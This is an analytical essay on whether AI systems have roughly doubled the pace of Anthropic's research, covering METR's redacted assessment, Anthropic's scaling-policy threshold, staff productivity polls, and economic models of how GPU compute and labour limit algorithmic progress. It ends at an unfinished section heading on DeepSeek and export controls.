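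METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, according to dprkay, and one of them named it as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

That redaction is one of many. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. It also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

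Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both points seem fair, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take the 80% almost entirely on trust, whereas they can argue about the 1.9 because the scores are on a public graph.

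METR disclosed some reasons for caution about its own independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

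The most dramatic but weakest evidence that Anthropic let METR publish comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. In October, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. A large speedup on one task can also mean a much smaller one overall. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the researcher finishes the same work only about 1.8 times as fast.

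People had doubted such surveys before. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size and wording, and cited its own research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Cotra, a researcher at METR, is more inclined to believe the October figure, because doubling the overall pace would require researchers to work many times faster. But that argument assumes that AI has doubled the pace, so it can't be evidence of the doubling.

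In interviews, Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. They said it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although they saw "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

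### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

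Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, since METR found a pace of about 2 and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. She didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her reading is reasonable, but the numbers are also consistent with another. The estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, which falls within the estimate's interval. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns overall capabilities. The policy also uses the *fastest* sustained rate as its baseline, which could be higher than Anthropic's average between March 2024 and October 2025. However, the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, and it requires only a plausible link to AI. Anthropic could therefore meet the conditions without anyone showing that the pace had doubled.

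In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

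The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the public report used that difference to place Anthropic below the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

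By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stood in relation to the policy.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner says both statements can be true, because the system card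 is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The filing therefore confirms that Anthropic expects AI to double its pace, but it doesn't provide a second measurement in addition to METR's.

Anthropic's response may make later measurements harder to interpret. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify either start date. At 29 points a year, a six-week delay corresponds to about 3 points, roughly the error on a single score. Longer delays could visibly flatten the curve, and observers would then have to work out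 whether Anthropic had hit a technical limit or chosen to slow down.

### Sixteen minutes of real research

Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising quickly but argues that they badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their own research, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's trend are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

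Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast, the remaining gaps would be a factor of about 4 at Google and 3 at OpenAI. That is around two doublings of the time horizon, or eight months of progress if it doubles every four months.

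Messy data can also easily distort an 80% time horizon. According to Naam, METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of four hours and a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose that 15% of real tasks fail whatever their length, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool breaks. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent then has to succeed on 94% of the others. On a logistic curve with time horizons of 16 and four hours, this would reduce the 80% time horizon from four hours to about one, and the 50% time horizon from 16 hours to about 11. If 20% of tasks were bound to fail, an agent would have to succeed on all the others to reach 80%.

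Naam knows about this problem and adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, which is why his 16 minutes is higher than the figure OpenAI reported. He says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. But a few percentage points of unavoidable failure can cut the result by hours, so it is hard to put much weight on a gap of exactly 33.

Naam's claim about growth is more relevant to whether progress has accelerated than the size of the gap, because dividing every time horizon by 33 would leave the doubling time unchanged. He thinks the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew slowly from June to October. If that continued for a year or two, it would be strong evidence that benchmark progress was diverging from progress on real work.

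So far, the evidence covers a few months at one company. OpenAI published a first set of figures in September for January to July, then extended the series in November with an updated method. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show growth. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers probably give their agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve. The success rate at a given task length can then stay flat even though the agents are getting better.

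METR and Naam could both be right. An agent that reliably handles 16-minute tasks can greatly speed up research if a person gives it many such tasks and checks the results, which is close to how Anthropic's researchers described their own use of AI. Naam's data are stronger evidence against agents already doing days of research alone than against this kind of speedup. He used little or no data from Anthropic, because it hadn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI had. Monthly success rates on a fixed kind of research task, starting before October 2025, would test Anthropic's acceleration much better than more scores on benchmarks that its models have nearly saturated.

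## How does the number of GPUs affect the pace of research?

METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI systems that help with research. Research still depends on GPUs, which run both those AI systems and the experiments that test their ideas.

### One stock of chips, three uses

With more GPUs, a company can train a larger model, run more experiments to find better methods, or run its finished models for more people. Todd points out that the revenue from customers buys more compute. The company's own researchers also use the models heavily, because AI agents now write much of their code.

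A GPU can do only one of these jobs at a time. The final training run takes a surprisingly small part of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. Estimates for several Chinese companies are similar.

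Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs and uses half of them to serve customers. If it divides the rest as OpenAI did, an average of 5,000 GPUs work on final training and 45,000 on experiments. The company could double its final training by giving up one experiment GPU in nine. To double its experiments, it would need nearly all the GPUs that serve customers. A company that is short of chips can therefore still train its largest model quite easily, and the shortage is more likely to reduce the number of ideas it tests. Outsiders who follow only training compute might not notice the reduction for some time.

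AI research assistants are the newest source of demand for GPUs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, so this could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.2% to 20%. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Willison (2026) posted on his blog shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

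OpenAI presumably expects to gain more from this spending than from using the same GPUs for experiments or sales. Nobody outside the companies can check, because none of them publishes how much inference compute its research uses. Theory doesn't help much yet either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems taking over research from people, sets aside shortages of training and experiment compute and leaves how chips are divided between uses to future work.

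### What if compute grows more slowly?

Researchers often split progress into two parts:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, which means that each year a developer needs a third as much compute to reach the same capability. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

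On a logarithmic scale, the right one for comparing rates of progress, the two parts add up: ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10. Here is what happens when one or both of them slow down:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Pace on a logarithmic scale | Months to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% | 10 |
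| 2× | 3× | 6× | 66% | 15 |
| 2× | 2× | 4× | 51% | 20 |
| none | 3× | 3× | 41% | 25 |
| none | 1.5× | 1.5× | 15% | 68 |

In the second row, the company still doubles its training compute every year, so it has more GPUs than ever, but its progress is a third slower. If algorithmic progress also needs compute and slows to twofold a year, the pace falls by half.

If a company doubles its training compute with a single large purchase, on top of the usual 15-fold growth, it gets about three months ahead of where it would have been. It keeps that lead, but the lead doesn't widen as it would with faster growth. Doubling the compute for experiments can help for longer, because the company finds new methods faster, at least until the easier ones run out.

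These percentages depend on how fast algorithms improve, which is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for pre-training at small scale, to tenfold a year for all methods together. Cutting compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year would slow progress by 23% if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and by 45% if they improve 1.5-fold.

### Do better algorithms also need GPUs?

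In the table's fourth row, compute stops growing and algorithms improve as fast as before. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) examined whether that is realistic in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm until a developer uses a lot of compute. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same performance.

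They used published results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts, a design in which only a few parts of a large network process each word. They classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations gave much smaller gains. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range, and rotary embeddings, a way to represent word order, each gave a gain of about 1.7 times.

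Sanderson and colleagues then trained small language models with nanoGPT, a compact public program for the purpose. They used two sizes, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and compared how many training steps each variant and the unmodified model needed to reach the same error:

| Innovation | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
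| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

(Multi-query and sparse attention are cheaper ways for a network to relate the words in a text to each other. FlashAttention does the original calculation with less shuffling of data inside the GPU.)

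As expected, the compute-dependent methods wasted compute in the smaller model and did almost no harm in the larger one. But they never helped, so the experiments don't show the large benefits that are supposed to appear at scale. The compute-independent methods are a bigger problem for the classification, because their combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. A gain that was independent of scale would have stayed about the same. All five values moved towards 1, but the experiments used only two model sizes, both small, so we can't tell where the values would end up.

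In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) suggests that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains. That looks too high, because multiplying the paper's estimates together and comparing them on a logarithmic scale gives a share between 85% and 90%. This is still a large majority, which fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most of the gains came from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

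However, an innovation that needs a lot of compute to produce large gains may need very little to discover. The transformer is the best example. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) calculated that training every model in the paper that introduced the transformer took a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP, all on one machine with eight GPUs.

Barnett did the same for 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. Nine needed negligible calculation, usually because they were faster ways to get the same mathematical result. Some of these still needed many GPUs at once. For example, testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, took almost no FLOP but required hardware equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Even so, a team with only eight H100s could have developed about half of the 36 innovations.

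Among the innovations that did need substantial compute, the amount required grew 2.5-fold a year. Chips were getting cheaper more slowly than that, so researchers were spending more on each innovation. But training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so the experiments were shrinking relative to the largest models.

This supports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments are now close to the size of the largest models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal some of the effects that appear only at scale.

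Barnett's totals are probably much too low for the research as a whole, because they include only the experiments in the final publications and leave out failed ideas and most later tests at larger scale. If experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute, failures and follow-up tests may well have used most of it. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so the half that needed little compute could have produced much more or much less than half the gains.

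The historical record has another limitation. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If compute stops growing at T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. Better algorithms would then be useless without more GPUs. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing and those were the methods worth finding. In a long shortage, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs, and there is little past evidence on how well they would do.

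### What limits researchers in practice?

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of AI researchers in the United States. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked them in 2022 whether a lack of GPUs was holding them back, and received 533 full or partial responses.

The researchers considered talent much more important than compute. For their most significant project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of compute.

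We can learn little from these answers about the companies that build frontier models. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities, and few of the others can have been training very large models. The researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough. People also choose projects that fit their equipment. One researcher wrote about deliberately picking projects that a lack of compute or data wouldn't block. Such a researcher might rarely have to abandon a project, even though more GPUs would make many other projects possible.

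In the survey, taken a few months before ChatGPT came out, 59% of researchers strongly agreed that compute had driven progress over the past decade, and 40% strongly agreed that it would drive progress over the next one. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% to 53%. Companies have since bought far more GPUs than before, so their leaders evidently disagreed with the researchers about compute, although better algorithms have also mattered a great deal.

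### Can faster researchers make up for fewer GPUs?

If talent is scarce, AI systems that do researchers' work should help a lot. How much they help depends on whether extra labour can replace experiments.

If a researcher spends three days designing an experiment and analysing its results, and the GPUs take three days to run it, each cycle takes six days. If AI makes the researcher ten times as fast, the cycle takes 3.3 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if design and analysis took no time, research would only go twice as fast. The researcher could use the spare time to run several experiments at once, but that takes more GPUs. Without more GPUs, the researcher could still think harder about which experiments are worth running.

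Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas form:

R = K^(1−b) × L^b

Here R is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is labour, and b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. If b is 0.5, each tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by √10, or about 3.2. More labour can therefore always make up for a lack of compute, though it takes more and more labour to do so.

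A more general formula lets the inputs be easier or harder to substitute:

R = ((1−b) × K^r + b × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form. Below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the total. The researcher who waits three days for results corresponds to a σ of 0.5. With b at 0.5 and experiment compute fixed, extra labour multiplies research as follows:

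| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The disagreement about whether GPUs will limit AI-driven research is largely a disagreement about which row is right.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from what companies bought. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so if companies responded by buying a lot more compute per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, the paper estimated σ at 2.58, which would make substitution easy.

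A second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, not just compute in general. As those models grow, each such experiment becomes more expensive, even though each calculation gets cheaper. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

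So the same data support both the top and bottom rows of the table. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as the final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio they assumed. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may not have.

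The assumption is a particular problem for the second model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when researchers were relatively expensive. The data are weak evidence on this, because there are only 27 observations and they are of total headcount, which includes staff who do no research.

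Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and suggest better ways to get an answer. A company could randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

There is some evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of AI research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If fewer experiments turn out to be useless, a company can learn more from the same GPUs. But it still has to test the good ideas, so its research is still limited by compute.

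### Does doubling progress take ten times the labour?

Cotra used the Cobb-Douglas form to estimate how much faster algorithms must be improving, given METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. If training compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so she estimates that algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

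Algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so b is 0.5 and labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which means 4 to 9 times for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human staff grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary gain in labour reaches about 10 times after several months.

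She means that every researcher would do ten days of work in one day. A company would gain less from having ten times the staff, because people on large teams get in each other's way. She calls the figure very uncertain, and it changes with the assumptions behind it.

Her starting figure of 2.5 to 3 is right if algorithms provided between half and two thirds of progress before the speed-up. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, algorithms provided only 41%. Algorithmic progress would then have to be 3.5 times as fast, and labour would have to increase 12-fold even before the easy ideas ran out.

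The exponent b matters more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development in general. If a company spends its money in the most effective way, an input's share of the cost equals its exponent. But AI companies spend unusually large amounts on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was only about a third of the cost of developing frontier models, which suggests a b closer to 0.33. The necessary gain in labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, would be:

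| Assumption about research | If algorithmic progress is 2 times as fast | If it is 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, b = 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, b = 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, b = 0.33 | 8 times | 27 times |
| σ = 2, b = 0.5 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
| σ = 0.5, b = 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, no amount of labour is enough. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, and AI acts only by adding labour, then experiments can't be as hard to replace as that row assumes. This would be indirect evidence against Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of σ.

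But AI probably does more than add labour. Agents can also make code run faster, so that each experiment needs fewer GPU-hours. Suppose that AI makes researchers four times as productive and halves the GPU-hours each experiment needs. With b at 0.5, research then goes √(4 × 2), or 2.8, times as fast. That is nearly the top of Cotra's range, which would take a ninefold gain in labour alone.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If algorithms used to provide half of progress, these figures correspond to gains in labour of about 2.6 and 25 times. Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the informal poll, but the agreement is less impressive given that reasonable assumptions produce anything from 3 to 27. In a METR survey of technical workers in early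 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, people reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, though most of them presumably had weaker models than Anthropic's staff had in October.

### Could the process keep itself going?

Cotra's calculation is about a speed-up that has already happened. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding GPUs and researchers, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms.

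They estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a 1% increase adds 0.065 points. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. Whether progress can sustain itself then depends on how much an extra ECI point helps research. If it makes research 15% more productive, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to about another 1%, which is just enough.

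To see how close AI companies are to the threshold of a 15% productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the reported gain is probably too high.

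The October poll does little to change this. Staff reported twice the productivity they had reported a few months earlier. Three months at 29 points a year is about 7 points, so even if we take the answers at face value, productivity rose about 10% per point.

The threshold is much less certain. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold a year, each 1% increase in effort would have raised efficiency by about 2%. The threshold would then fall to 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining.

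Another adjustment raises the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues got their 15 points by comparing different models. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the 15 points may be due to algorithms. Within Meta's LLaMA families, where the training recipe stays the same, the estimate by Ho and colleagues converts to only about 9 points for a tenfold increase in compute, which would raise the threshold to about 26%. This estimate comes from a dozen models, so it isn't clearly better, but the true threshold could easily be half or almost twice the published one.

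The loop could also weaken as AI uses up the improvements it is good at finding. Suppose that AI can optimise the steps that make up half the cost of training, but not the rest. If AI makes those steps ten times as efficient, the total cost falls by 45%. Making them infinitely efficient would save only another 5% of the original cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

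They cite an experiment that seems to show this on a small scale. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns diminished much less as spending rose. The agents' results come from a single run, so they're weak evidence about what agents in general can do.

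In a note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers wrote that the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the loop. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

A loop that falls short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration could still eventually make progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. At 9% a point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, which leads to another of 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace is therefore compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

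Such a loop multiplies the growth that comes from adding researchers and GPUs, but doesn't replace it. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year, progress would eventually be about a third slower than otherwise, with or without AI's help. It would slow more if experiment compute also grew more slowly.

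## What have GPU shortages done, and how fast can supply grow?

If research depends on GPUs, progress should slow when companies can't get enough of them and pick up again when the chips arrive. People have made versions of this claim since at least 2022, and we can now compare it with estimates of how many chips Nvidia delivered.

### Do lulls follow shortages?

In 2022 the essayist Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, described a GPU shortage in which many people had never got hold of an A100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, and researchers still relied heavily on a model from five years earlier. He expected big orders from companies such as Google and Facebook to come into use over the next two years. In August 2023, when the A100's successor, the H100, was scarce, Romero (2023), in *The GPU Shortage Has Forced AI Companies to Take a Break*, wrote that AI progress was slowing and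 that the break could last until 2024. *Is LLM progress slowing?* relays a similar view from the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, who thought models had barely improved since GPT-4 because companies weren't using much more compute for training, and that clusters of 100,000 H100s would change this.

Epoch AI estimates deliveries in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100. Adding up Nvidia's models gives these totals:

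| Quarter | Nvidia's deliveries, in H100-equivalents | At the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 | |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | ChatGPT |
| Q1 2023 | 92,000 | GPT-4 |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 | No clear advance on GPT-4 |
| Q1 2024 | 571,000 | Claude 3 Opus |
| Q3 2024 | 832,000 | o1-preview |

Nvidia's quarterly deliveries grew almost sixfold during 2023, but buyers were still short of GPUs because demand had grown even faster after ChatGPT. Research can speed up even while a shortage gets worse, because researchers may still be getting more GPUs than before.

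GPU deliveries explain the timing of progress better than shortages do. GPUs take time to install, and a large model takes months to train and test, so a delay of about a year between delivery and better models seems plausible. Deliveries were flat for most of 2022, and the best models barely improved in the year after GPT-4. Deliveries rose sharply from spring 2023, and progress sped up about a year later.

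But the pattern doesn't hold after that. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If progress follows capacity by a year, it should have slowed in 2025. Instead, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising in a straight line until September 2026. The claim could still be true, because the world's total stock of AI compute still tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI's share of it was growing. But the claim has only one good match, and reasoning models could also explain that one.

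The timing also doesn't fit SemiAnalysis's prediction. Colossus 1, in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues date the speed-up in the frontier's trend to five months earlier, so clusters of that size can't have started it.

The GPU shortage of 2020 to 2022 mostly hurt hobbyists and researchers with small budgets. Gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent". OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but DeepMind and Google trained models larger than GPT-3 in the meantime. DeepMind's corrected rule for dividing compute between network size and training text also gave companies a reason to rethink their plans, regardless of chip supply.

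The latest shortage fits even worse with the idea that shortages slow progress. Anthropic was running out of compute in late 2025, just when its models started improving faster, by METR's estimates. All the main components of AI chips have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. A shortage that has lasted over three years can't explain why progress was faster in some of those years than in others.

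I think the timing is little more than coincidence. A company may well have to postpone a model because its GPUs are late, but the frontier depends on whichever company is least delayed.

### A model that costs as much as the US economy produces

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for CSET, made the most detailed forecast that compute would run short. They started from OpenAI's finding that the training compute of the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold a year. Their unit was the petaFLOPS-day, the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, and they estimated that one cost about $450 on Google's chips. By the end of 2021, the trend called for a model that took a million petaFLOPS-days and cost $450 million. The projected cost m months later is

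cost = $450 million × 2^(m/3.4)

In October 2022, this projected cost passes the $3.5 billion that the United States spent on a fusion laboratory. It passes the cost of finding the Higgs boson in May 2023 and US gross domestic product in June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

Lohn and Musser didn't expect anyone to spend such sums, and concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They were right. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (5.8 million petaFLOPS-days), which would have cost about $2.6 billion at the 2022 price. If the old trend had continued until Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run would have used nearly a thousand times as much compute.

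A year before GPT-4's release, they also guessed that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, about 120 times as much as GPT-3. Sevilla's later estimate was close to this.

The paper's estimate of chip supply was much too high, but the error hardly affected its forecast. The paper estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, and warned that this was probably too high. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia delivered about 830,000 of its leading chips in 2022. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, correcting this 42-fold error brings forward the date at which one model would need every available chip by only about 18 months, from the end of 2025 to mid-2024.

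Their main mistake was overestimating how much the break would matter. They thought algorithms were unlikely to improve fast enough to make up for slower growth in compute. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a third slower than 11.5-fold on a logarithmic scale. Yet progress on the main indices sped up in 2024.

The old trend may also never have been typical. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its date, and the four- to fivefold yearly growth that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also uses goes back to 2010. If the old trend wasn't typical, there was much less of a slowdown to recover from.

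### DeepSeek and the export controls

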